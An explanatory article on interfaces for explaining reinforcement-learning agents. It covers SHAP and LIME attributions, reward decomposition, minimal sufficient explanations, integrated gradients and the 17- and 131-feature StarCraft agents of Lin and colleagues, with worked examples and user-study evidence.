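# Interfaces for inspecting many feature attributions and action values

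## What these explanations show and why their length matters

The field of explainable artificial intelligence develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Many of its methods produce a list with one number for each property of the situation, and the number's sign shows whether that property pushed the output up or down. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to designing explanations for people without technical training, includes such lists among twelve forms that lay readers can follow. A system that chooses between actions can also show what it predicts for each one.

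A person can read such a list at a glance when it has six or eight entries. Some systems have more than a hundred for every action, so someone has to decide which to show first, how to group them, and which to hide until the user asks.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) includes an example of a short explanation screen. The example is from Lunar Lander, a small physics simulation in which a program, called the agent, steers a rocket ship down to a target area. At each step the agent can fire the main engine, the left engine or the right engine, or do nothing. The screen shows a moment when the ship is falling fast and rotating clockwise. Firing the main engine has the highest predicted value, firing the right engine has a slightly lower value, and the other two actions have much lower values.

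Each action has bars below it for eight things the agent predicts will follow, including distance from the target, velocity, tilt, engine use and a safe landing. Another set of bars breaks down the main engine's lead over each alternative. The velocity bar dominates the comparison with doing nothing, which makes sense because an unpowered ship keeps falling. Velocity and safe landing matter most in the comparison with the left engine, which also fits the physics because the left engine would speed up the spin. The tiny lead over the right engine comes from distance and where the right leg lands, and Lin and colleagues concede that this reason is "more arbitrary".

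Even this small screen has 56 bars. Its eight features and four actions give 32 predictions, and comparing the winning action with the other three adds 24 contributions. In general, *n* features and *k* actions give *nk* predictions and *n*(*k* − 1) contributions, so with a hundred features the same screen would have 700 bars.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is the situation at one moment, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward the agent predicts if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

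Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and β a discount factor just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Lin and colleagues set β to 0.99 for the lander, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The trained agent takes whichever action has the highest value. The values show how strongly the agent favours an action but not why, which the bars are meant to explain.

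### How the bars add up

A feature attribution is a number for each feature saying how much it contributed to an output, or to a difference between two outputs. There are many ways to compute one. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features and measuring what changes. The two best known are SHAP and LIME, and both produce additive attributions, in which the contributions and a fixed starting value sum to the model's output, or come close to it:

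f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

In SHAP, the starting value φ₀ is the model's average prediction, and each later φ is one feature's share of the difference between that average and the prediction being explained. Suppose a model's prediction averages 10 when no feature is known, 14 when only feature A is known, 12 when only B is known, and 20 when both are known. If A comes first, A adds 4 and B adds 6. If B comes first, B adds 2 and A adds 8. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so A gets 6 and B gets 4, which bring the starting value of 10 up to 20. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that this averaging is the only additive scheme with three properties: the values sum exactly to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

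The example also shows how easily a reader can misread a correct bar. A's bar is 6, but removing A lowers the prediction by 8, from 20 to 12. The bar averages A's effect over the orders in which features can be added, so its length depends on the other features. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the list grows, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each new feature and passes 10³⁰ at a hundred features. Lundberg and Lee therefore supply approximations, and the bars in a long list will often be estimates.

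*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which builds a simple stand-in for the model around one case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case (a text with some words deleted, say), runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The designer sets a cap, K, on how many features the sum may use. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left other values to future work. The cap makes the stand-in less accurate, and Lundberg and Lee point out that, regardless of the cap, LIME's usual settings can produce a sum that doesn't exactly match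 the model's output.

An interface for inspecting an agent usually breaks down the difference in value between two actions. In an invented example, firing the main engine has a value of 50 and doing nothing has a value of 42. The difference of 8 might consist of +9 for velocity, +2 for landing and −3 for fuel. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound when its parts add up exactly to the difference, as they do here. Explaining the difference can give a different picture from explaining each value separately. If two engines burn the same amount of fuel, fuel can strongly affect the value of firing each one but contribute nothing to the choice between them.

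### Four meanings of "feature"

Researchers use the word for four different things, and "a hundred features" is a different sort of burden in each case.

An input feature is a property of the current situation that the model receives, such as a patient's age or the lander's velocity. A model can have a huge number of input features even if the list for any one case is short. For example, an email classifier may have an input for every word in its vocabulary, while a given message contains only a few dozen of those words. Designers can also group inputs for display, as LIME does when it marks patches of an image instead of single pixels.

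Reward types are meaningful parts of the reward that the agent tracks separately. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent to play a simple war game with six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. An action's value is the sum of its values for each type. The number of types depends on how finely the designer splits the gains and losses, and merging two types shortens the list without changing the action's total value.

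Predicted features, such as those on the lander's screen, are properties of the future that an agent forecasts for each action. They do not have to be rewards; one could be the time spent in some region. Their number depends on how much detail the designer wants about the future. Lin and colleagues built agents with 17 and with 131 predicted features for the same game. The agent forecasts every feature for every action, so the number of forecasts is the number of features times the number of actions.

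Features learned inside a neural network are patterns of internal activity that form during training. No designer chose or named them, so a researcher has to find them and work out, usually from examples, what each one responds to. The number of features found depends on the search method as well as the network. A long list of features is harder to interpret than a long list of forecasts because the feature labels are guesses that could be wrong.

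### How researchers measure understanding

All these displays are designed for people to understand quickly and accurately. Speed is the simpler of the two to measure, since researchers only need to time how long each person takes to answer a question. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) treats response time as a proxy for cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, but calls it very noisy. A person may answer quickly because the display is clear or because they have given up on understanding it, so response time is most informative alongside the share of correct answers.

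There are several tests of accuracy, and they do not all measure the same thing. In forward simulation, a person sees the inputs and the explanation and predicts the system's output. In a similar test, people study explanations of an agent's earlier actions and then predict its next action in a new situation, which shows whether they learned anything they can apply there. Gyevnar and Towers note that people may guess the right action when there are few to choose from (on the lander's screen, a blind guess is right one time in four), and that the test cannot be used with explanations that already contain the answer. They also describe tests in which people identify the agent's overall goal or say what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

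Other researchers ask people to describe how the agent works. Anderson and colleagues had people write down how the agent made its decisions, then scored the answers against the concepts that governed it. This measures a person's mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works. A person who can describe an agent well may still fail to predict its actions. For example, they may grasp that it maximises its future score but be unable to work out which target it will attack next.

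The most practical test of these explanations is whether people can use them to find faults. Lin and colleagues give an example from Cart Pole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. When the cart was close to the right edge, the agent pushed left, and the bars showed the edge as the main reason. When the researchers mirrored the situation, the agent should have pushed right, but it still pushed left, towards the edge, and the bars showed the angle of the pole outweighing the danger of the edge. They concluded that the agent had not learned to respect the left boundary and needed more training there. The example is a good demonstration of what the bars can reveal, but the people reading them had designed the method, and an outsider might not have spotted the fault.

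Many studies ask people how well they understood an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings measure users' opinions, not whether the explanation works, and that the answers may depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it seems especially right for users of long lists. Someone who misreads a bar gets no signal of the mistake and may feel as confident as someone who reads it correctly. A dense screen can also impress people who learned little from it, and a short one can feel clear because it omits complicating details.

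### Why long lists are hard to read

The usual reason for expecting a limit is human memory. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can hold about seven "chunks" in short-term memory, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real capacity is three to five chunks. He added that such limits are useful only if researchers carefully state the conditions under which they appear. He also raised the possibility that the limit on the number of chunks comes from the focus of attention, while other temporary stores lose their contents over time.

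How many bars are too many depends on the layout, the task and the reader, so a fixed rule of four or seven bars per screen would be a mistake. Only experiments can settle the number for a given case. The bars stay on the screen, so nobody has to memorise them. Readers can sort them by length and skip the ones near zero, and a reader who knows the game can take a dozen bars about one base as a single fact, that the base is in trouble. Memory limits matter when someone has to hold several contributions in mind at once, for instance to judge whether five small reasons against an action outweigh two large ones in favour. They matter more when the numbers for two actions are on different screens, because the reader then has to remember one set while looking at the other.

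Much of the later work on agents starts from principles that Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* for systems that users correct. Anderson and colleagues restate them as four principles: be iterative, be sound, be complete, and do not overwhelm the user. Iterative explanations let people build up their understanding over many exchanges with the system. In a sound explanation, everything should be true of the system, and the model should not be made to look simpler than it is. This is a broader requirement than the exact sums of Lin and colleagues. A complete explanation leaves out nothing important that the model uses.

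Kulesza and colleagues had evidence for the middle two. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people built their best mental models from the most complete explanations and distrusted the least sound ones. Their own prototype sorted messages into folders by topic and showed which words had counted towards each decision. It raised people's understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as a traditional system did. That comparison tested the explanations and controls together, so it provides little evidence about how many words the display should have shown.

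With a handful of features, the last two principles are easy to satisfy together, because a complete list is also short. Each added feature lengthens the complete list, but the reader can't absorb any more than before. Kulesza and colleagues consider a model with 10,000 features. A display of the ten most telling ones is readable but incomplete. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree is also readable, but it describes a different model. Kulesza and colleagues preferred to change the model, choosing a simple one and selecting its features so that there was less to explain. That is sensible for sorting email, but much less attractive where the extra features make the system better at its job.

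Shortening the list also means that the bars no longer add up to the preference they are meant to explain, as when an interface shows ten accurate bars out of a hundred. An "everything else" bar restores the sum, but if the other ninety features contribute +40 and −39, that bar shows +1 and hides a large conflict. A minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of reasons for an action that outweighs all the reasons against it, gives a principled place to cut, though it too leaves out most of the list. Lin and colleagues recommend an on-demand display when there are many features. It keeps every number available and shows only a few at a time, but people open what looks worth opening, and at first they have only the summary to judge by.

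## Bars for each type of reward

Designers often build an agent's reward from named parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward summed more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. In ordinary training, the agent receives only the sum, so it learns one value for each action, and nobody can tell which parts of the reward that value came from. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave their agents the separate parts, trained them to learn a value for each part, and built a viewer that displays those values as bars.

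Their simplest example is cliff-world, a small grid in which the agent moves north, south, east or west. It has four reward types: cliff, monster, gold and treasure. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar. The two treasures are worth 1 and 15 points. The monster carries a penalty, which is 20 points in the paper's text but 2 in a caption. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure.

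The agent learns one value per type for every action, so the gold value of moving north counts only the gold that will follow. The four values add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Q_cliff(s, a) + Q_monster(s, a) + Q_gold(s, a) + Q_treasure(s, a)

The sum is exact because it adds the same rewards in a different order. Totaling a year's spending by category gives the same figure as totaling it by day, and the same is true of averages over possible futures. But all four values have to describe the same policy. If the gold value describes one route through the grid and the treasure value describes another, their sum is not the value of any route the agent could take.

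### Why the learning rule matters

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of type c, and arrives in a new state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + β Q_c(s′, a′)

where β is the discount factor and a′ is the next action. Everything that happens after the first step enters through that last term, so the choice of a′ determines which future the bar describes.

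*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA, a method to make agents learn faster. For each reward type, HRA sets a′ to the action that is best for that type alone. For example, an agent might reach a fork where it can take either the left path to 10 points of gold or the right path to 15 points of treasure. HRA's gold value is based on the left path and its treasure value on the right, so they add up to 25 points, although the agent can get at most 15. The sum of the separate best cases is never less than the best achievable total, and it is often more.

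Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule, which they call decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. It adds up the values of all the types for each action in s′, finds the action with the highest total, and uses that action to update every type. At the fork, it updates both types using the right path, so gold gets 0, treasure gets 15, and the sum is correct. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) includes HRA's formula and one that uses drQ's rule, which differ by a summation sign in the choice of next action.

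A third rule, drSARSA, uses the action the agent takes next during training, including random exploratory moves. Its values all describe one policy, but because that policy includes these moves, a path along a cliff edge can look worse than it would be for the finished agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that this can produce unintuitive explanations, though drSARSA did about as well as drQ in their cliff-world results.

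HRA's rule has a weakness that Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already reported in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They found that learning each part's best future separately leads to behaviour that is suboptimal overall, while the SARSA rule avoids this. Van Seijen and colleagues knew the earlier work and accepted the loss in exchange for faster learning. Their agent scored 25,304 points in Ms. Pac-Man from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player.

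That agent would have been hard to explain with bars. It had a separate reward function for each of more than 150 objects and chose among nine actions, so a single moment would need over 1,350 bars. Its values also came from a variant of HRA that predicts what would follow if Ms. Pac-Man moved at random. These values can add up correctly because they all assume the same policy, but they describe random movement rather than what the agent will do.

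For drQ, Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted a rule from research on cooperating agents and supplied a missing convergence proof. The total converges to the value of the best policy, and each type's value converges to its correct share, as long as training keeps revisiting every state and action and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. The proof covers agents that store a separate number for every state, action and type. Larger problems need a neural network to estimate those numbers, and the rule has no such guarantee there.

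### Gold that the agent would never collect

Cliff-world is small enough to calculate the true values exactly, so Juozapaitis and colleagues could check the bars against them. They trained neural-network versions of all three methods. The drQ and drSARSA agents found the best route, and their values nearly matched the true ones. HRA did not learn to play well, and its values stayed far from the true ones.

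The bars showed why the HRA agent failed in the cell directly below the treasure. It should have moved up, which would have ended the episode, but it moved right, hit the wall, and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out. Its treasure bars were about the same for every action, but the three actions that did not end the episode also had a bar for gold. The gold value was calculated as if the agent would go on to collect gold among the cliffs, and the treasure value as if it would go to the treasure. The discount factor was 0.99, so delaying the treasure by one step reduced its value by only 1%, and even a small value for gold the agent never collected could outweigh that. After hitting the wall, the agent was in the same cell with the same values, so it made the same choice again.

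These bars correctly explained the choice in that HRA picks the action with the highest sum, and the gold bar made the chosen action's sum the highest. They would also pass Lin and colleagues' test of soundness, because they add up to the preference. But they were wrong as predictions, since the agent was never going to collect the gold. A developer who knows how HRA works can use such a bar to find the fault, but anyone who takes it as a forecast will be misled.

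### Cutting the list down to the reasons that decide

To compare two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the values of one from the values of the other, type by type. The result is a reward difference explanation, or RDX:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive bar shows a reason to choose a₁ over a₂, and a negative bar shows a reason not to. Members of the same group had introduced the RDX earlier, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues), for programs in which the programmer leaves some choices to reinforcement learning.

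The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens an RDX to the bars that decide the comparison. It has a positive part and a negative part.

The disadvantage is the sum of all the reasons against the chosen action. The positive half contains the largest reasons in favour, just enough for their sum to exceed the disadvantage. The negative half shows why none of those reasons could be left out. It contains the largest reasons against the action, just enough for their sum to exceed what the positive half adds up to without its smallest reason.

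Suppose an action has reasons in its favour of +20, +12, +6 and +2, and reasons against it of −15, −8, −3 and −1. The reasons against add up to a disadvantage of 27. The largest reason in favour is only 20, but 20 and 12 make 32, so they form the positive half. Without the 12, the positive half falls to 20, which is the amount the negative half must exceed. The largest reason against is 15, so the negative half also needs the 8, which brings it to 23 and leaves four bars instead of eight.

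The reader can now see that the two large advantages together outweigh all the disadvantages and that neither would be enough alone. But the four bars add up to +9 and the full list to +13, so an interface that shows the MSX should show the true total next to it.

Sometimes the method doesn't shorten the list at all. If there are ten reasons of +3 each and one of −28, any nine of the positive reasons total only 27, so all ten are needed and the display still has eleven bars. If the negative reason were −2, one +3 would be enough and the display would have two bars. It would also have two bars if the negative reason stayed at −28 but the 30 positive points were split into one reason of +29 and nine tiny ones. The length of an MSX therefore depends on how close the decision is and how evenly the points are spread, as well as on the number of reasons. The method is likely to shorten the list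 least for close decisions, which are probably the ones users most want explained.

Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both halves empty when there are no reasons against the chosen action. (Read strictly, their formula would still require one reason in favour, because the sum must exceed zero.) A screen that follows this convention needs a message saying that the action is at least as good on every reward type, or the user will see only a blank chart.

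The evidence that MSXs are usually short comes from small problems. Erwig and colleagues used a grid where an agent collects fruit and risks lightning strikes, with nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. They compared every pair of actions and found that a single reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. Their MSX included only the reasons in favor, so this count leaves out the bars that the later version would add for reasons against.

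### An older definition with a stricter test

The idea comes from Khan, Poupart and Black's *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009). They worked with systems whose designers had specified the probability of every outcome, so that the systems could calculate the best action without learning from trial and error. One system recommended courses to undergraduates, and another prompted people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands.

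Khan and colleagues divide an action's value into terms, each of which is a reward multiplied by how often the person can expect to reach the situation that earns it. An explanation is sufficient if its terms are enough to show that the recommended action beats every alternative, even if all the omitted terms take their worst possible values. Suppose the best action is worth 50, with terms of 30, 15 and 5, and the runner-up is worth 40. If the worst possible value of the last term is 0, the first two are enough, because 45 is more than 40. If its worst value is −10, the first two guarantee a total of only 35, and the explanation needs all three.

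The later MSX is easier to satisfy. It compares the chosen action with one alternative at a time, and it uses the disadvantages the agent predicts rather than worst-case ones. Erwig and colleagues point out that an action may beat different alternatives for different reasons, and the older definition has to include them all. Juozapaitis and colleagues add that their version shows the user the negative reasons. But a pairwise MSX proves less. If an agent has four actions, it takes three pairwise MSXs to show that its choice beats all the others.

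Even under the stricter definition, the explanations were short. The handwashing system had up to 19 terms, but Khan and colleagues never needed more than six of them in 382 randomly generated starting states. Explanations generally got longer as the best two actions got closer in value. On average, the second-best action was worth 51% as much as the best where two terms were enough, and 69% where six were needed.

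Khan and colleagues also showed the course recommendations to 37 students, who each rated three of the system's explanations. In 71% of the ratings, students said the explanation gave them extra information that helped them decide. They initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those. These results are mostly opinions, so they don't establish how well the students understood the system. Students also kept asking to compare the recommendation with the courses they preferred, and the researchers extended the system to show the same terms for both choices.

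### What the viewer revealed

The 2019 viewer is designed for comparisons of this kind. The user loads one or more trained agents and a saved trajectory, a recording of the states and actions in one run. They can step through the recording and see each agent's choice, the total value of each action, and how that value divides among the reward types. When the user selects two actions, the viewer shows the RDX and the MSX for that pair. The user still has to decide which moments and pairs of actions to look at.

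Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the viewer on Lunar Lander with eight reward types. Four came from the task itself: crashing, landing safely, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. The other four were shaping rewards, extra points that designers add to guide learning, for the ship's angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. The drQ agent learned to land reliably, but the bars showed that the shaping rewards drove almost all its choices. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance. A designer would want to know this, because such an agent could go wrong wherever the shaping rewards conflict with the real goal.

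The HRA agent never learned to land. It flew out of the frame or tipped over and crashed, and its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The split values also exposed a training error. HRA predicted large positive values for reward types that could only be penalties, such as speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could push some estimates slightly above zero, and later updates built on those estimates and amplified the error. A single total would have hidden the problem, because a total in Lunar Lander can be positive.

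Juozapaitis and colleagues made these discoveries with their own viewer, as a demonstration for reinforcement learning practitioners. They did not run a user study with it. Anderson and colleagues separately tested reward bars with 124 people.

### Splitting the value by time

Reward types show what the agent expects to gain but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the difference with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split by time step, they are:

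Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers to go down only because the coins come sooner. An RDX for this choice would show +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for the chest, which looks like a preference for coins.

To produce such lists, Towers and colleagues have the network predict a separate reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later, so the list adds up to the action value. During training, the target for each prediction is the one before it in the next state's list, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games and found little or no loss in performance. In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared the lists for firing and doing nothing. The difference spiked once in each direction and then settled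 near zero, which suggests that waiting would only delay the same reward. The two spikes would have nearly cancelled out in a single total.

The agents that Towers and colleagues trained predicted 40 steps ahead, which is already a long list for each action. Designers can shorten it by grouping neighbouring steps, so that six bars of five steps each cover the next 30 steps, but the bars then show timing less precisely. Towers and colleagues left combining time steps with reward types to future work.

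Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, built a method that splits an action's value by time step as well as by reward type. It learns the total expected over the next step, the next two steps, and so on, then subtracts neighbouring totals to find what each step adds. It can also do this for the probabilities of events. They tested it on a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger before running out of fuel, with a 10% chance that traffic blocks any move. With 10 units of fuel, the charts showed that the taxi would probably collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish around step 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not collect the passenger until about step 18. The reader can see the agent's plan and the fuel level at which it changes, but has much more to look at, since six events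 over 30 steps make 180 probabilities for one action and 360 for a comparison of two.

Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact calculations and judged them reliable. The average errors were very small, but for actions the agent did not choose, the largest error in the probability of dropping off the passenger at a given step averaged 0.44 across ten training runs. Comparisons depend on those unchosen actions, so a user could occasionally see a badly wrong contrast without any warning. The researchers did not run a user study.

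Towers did test people's understanding in a later thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025). A language model turned the predicted rewards into a written summary for non-technical users, and 100 participants tried to identify an agent's goal from this and other explanations. Towers reports that the explanations about the future, which included this summary and videos of similar past decisions, were significantly more effective than the two baselines. Participants read the written summary, so the result is little evidence of how well they would have read 40 bars.

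Reward splitting is also used in more general software, such as Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, an open-source platform for training and inspecting teams of agents. Kitware developed it with Penn State University under a US Army programme. Its web interface puts reward charts next to replays and can show two episodes side by side, so a user can see when the agents favour reaching an objective over fighting. Kitware says its development process includes user studies, but its page gives no results from them. It also plans to let designers combine reward types non-linearly, in which case the separate values would no longer add up to the total. Lin and colleagues had already faced this problem with predicted features and adapted the MSX to handle it.

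## A StarCraft agent explained with 17 and with 131 features

Bars for reward types are of little use when the reward has only one part. In Tug of War, a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built inside StarCraft II, the agent gets 1 point for winning and nothing for losing. Someone watching it play would rather know what it predicts will happen during the game, such as which base will be damaged and by which enemy units. The embedded self-prediction (ESP) model makes an agent predict such events and calculate its action values from the predictions. Lin and colleagues first posted the work in October 2020 and presented it in 2021 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They trained one ESP agent with 17 predicted features and another with 131, so the game is useful for studying how explanations change as the number of features grows.

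### Building the forecasts into the agent

An ordinary action value adds up future reward. A generalized value function (GVF) adds up any other quantity that the designer can measure at each step:

Q_f(s, a) = expected value of f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the amount of the feature now, f₁ the amount one step later, and γ a discount factor. The forecast assumes that the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. If the feature is 1 whenever a cart is near the edge of its track and 0 otherwise, the GVF is roughly the time the cart will spend near the edge. If the feature is the change in a base's health at each step, the GVF is the total change to come. Neither total shows when the cart will be near the edge or when the base's health will change. Ruggeri and colleagues split GVFs by time step to recover the timing, but splitting 131 forecasts over 30 steps would produce 3,930 numbers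 for each action.

A designer could attach GVFs to a finished agent as a kind of commentary. The forecasts for two actions might then differ greatly in fuel use, but the user could not tell whether fuel had anything to do with the choice, because the agent might ignore those forecasts. ESP rules this out by making the forecasts the only route to the action value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a), …, Qₙ(s, a))

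One neural network produces the n forecasts. A second network, the combining function C, computes a single value from those forecasts alone, so any difference between the values of two actions must come from their forecasts. Reward bars are a special case in which the agent forecasts each type of reward and C adds them up.

The forecasts depend on the policy, the policy picks the action with the highest value, and the values in turn depend on the forecasts. Lin and colleagues train both networks at once. Each update to the forecasting network moves each forecast towards the amount of its feature just observed plus the discounted forecast for the next state. The forecast for the next state assumes the action with the highest overall value, as in drQ. The combining function learns from the reward in the usual way, and its updates leave the forecasting network unchanged. Otherwise, training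 could turn the forecast labelled "fuel" into whatever number best predicted a win, and explanations using that label would be wrong.

Lin and colleagues proved that a version that stores its values in tables converges to the best policy, and that its forecasts come as close as desired to the correct values. The proof assumes that the training targets are updated infrequently enough and that the features can distinguish situations with different values. A poor set of features might give two actions the same forecasts even though one wins and the other loses. The proof does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

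Someone also has to choose the features. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed features are controversial in deep learning, but they argue that many applications already have suitable ones and that better explanations will often justify the effort. They suggest starting with the variables that describe the situation and the reward, then adding simple facts about how an episode can end. This method is easy to follow, but it can easily produce a very long list of features.

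### Dividing the difference between two actions

If C is a weighted sum, a feature's contribution to a preference is its weight times the difference between the two forecasts. But a weighted sum may be too simple for a game. For example, damage to an enemy base may be worth much more if it destroys the base. Lin and colleagues therefore allow C to be non-linear and calculate each feature's contribution with integrated gradients, a method that compares an input with a "baseline" input. They use the less preferred action as the baseline.

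The derivation starts at the forecasts for the less preferred action, x_b, and moves in a straight line to those for the preferred action, x_a. At a fraction α of the way along, the forecasts are x_b + α(x_a − x_b). Over a tiny step dα, feature i changes by Δᵢdα, where Δᵢ is the full difference between its two forecasts. This changes C by Δᵢdα times the slope of C with respect to that feature. Adding up all the features and all the steps gives

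C(x_a) − C(x_b) = θ₁Δ₁ + θ₂Δ₂ + … + θₙΔₙ

where θᵢ is the average slope along the line:

θᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂xᵢ) dα

The integrated-gradient explanation (IGX) has one bar per feature, with length θᵢΔᵢ, and the bar lengths add up to the difference between the action values.

Suppose C multiplies two forecasts, x and y. The forecasts are (3, 2) for the preferred action, which gives a value of 6, and (1, 1) for the other, which gives a value of 1. On the line from (1, 1) to (3, 2), x = 1 + 2α and y = 1 + α. The slope with respect to x is y, which averages 1.5, and the slope with respect to y is x, which averages 2, so the weights are 1.5 and 2. Multiplying them by the differences in the forecasts, 2 and 1, gives contributions of 3 and 2, which sum to the difference in value, 5.

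These weights apply only to this pair of actions. Suppose a third action predicts (1, 0) and so has a value of 0. Comparing the first action with the second gives bars of 3 and 2, and comparing the second with the third gives 0 and 1, which add up to 3 and 3. Comparing the first action directly with the third gives 2 and 4, which has the same total of 6 but different bars. A user of reward bars can work out a third comparison from two others, but an interface for IGX has to calculate each pair separately.

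A correct total doesn't determine how much credit each feature deserves, either. In the first example, SHAP, which averages over feature orders, also gives 3 and 2. But if C were x²y and the two actions predicted (1, 1) and (0, 0), integrated gradients would give x two-thirds of the difference and SHAP would give it half. Both explanations are sound in Lin and colleagues' sense.

The agents' software approximates the integral with 30 steps, so the bars add up to only approximately the exact sum. If each step used the slope at its starting point, the contributions in the first example would total 4.93 instead of 5. The method suits long lists because a single slope calculation covers every feature, so an IGX with 131 features needs the same 30 steps as one with 17.

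Lin and colleagues expect a full IGX to overwhelm users when there are many features, so they adapt the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) to it. Their MSX shows only positive contributions, so users learn which advantages were enough to determine the choice, but not which disadvantages they outweighed.

### The rules of Tug of War

The map has a top lane and a bottom lane. Each player has a base at one end of each lane, and the first to destroy either enemy base wins. The game runs in waves of 30 seconds. Before each wave, a player chooses one lane and which buildings to buy there. Every building produces one soldier of its type at the start of each wave. The soldiers walk towards the enemy base and fight whatever they meet in their lane, without further orders from the player.

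There are three types of soldier. Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. Players can also save up for up to three pylons, buildings that raise their income, but they risk being short of soldiers in the meantime. If no base has fallen after 40 waves, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

An action is one combination of purchases, so the number of possible actions ranges from tens to thousands, depending on how much money the player has. The agent makes at most 40 decisions in a game and gets no reward until the end, which makes it hard to learn which purchases led to the win or loss.

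### What the longer list adds

The agent with 17 features predicts the damage that each of the three soldier types will do to each of the four bases, which makes 12 features. Four more indicate which base will have the lowest health at the end, and the last is whether the game will reach wave 40. The larger agent keeps these subjects and adds much more detail. Lin and colleagues' descriptions and numbering of its features imply the following breakdown:

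| What the agent predicts | How the features multiply | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Which base decides the game, and how | 4 bases × 2 ways to lose | 8 |
| Future income | 2 players | 2 |
| Soldiers produced | 3 types × 2 lanes × 2 players | 12 |
| Surviving soldiers in each zone | 3 types × 5 zones × 2 lanes × 2 players | 60 |
| Damage to bases | 3 types × 4 bases | 12 |
| Damage between soldiers | 3 attackers × 3 targets × 2 lanes × 2 players | 36 |
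| Whether the game reaches wave 40 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **131** |

Nearly half of the features on the list predict where the surviving soldiers will be. Each forecast is easy to understand, but the list is long because the designers wanted the same few facts for every combination of soldier, place and player.

The agent with 131 features did not play better than the one with 17. Lin and colleagues trained each agent ten times from scratch, and the 17-feature version consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%, with more stable results than the 131-feature version. They also trained ordinary deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate action values without forecasting named features. The ESP agents did at least as well as the DQNs in Tug of War and about as well in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole.

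One of the ordinary agents had the same layers as the ESP agent but was not trained on the named features. It consistently failed to learn when all its information had to pass through 17 unnamed numbers, and it learned slowly with 131. Lin and colleagues suspect that 17 numbers were too narrow a channel. The ESP agent learned well through an equally narrow channel, so training it to forecast base damage seems to have put useful information there. For this game, the longer list had no performance advantage, so a designer would have reason to prefer it only if people wanted the extra detail in the explanations.

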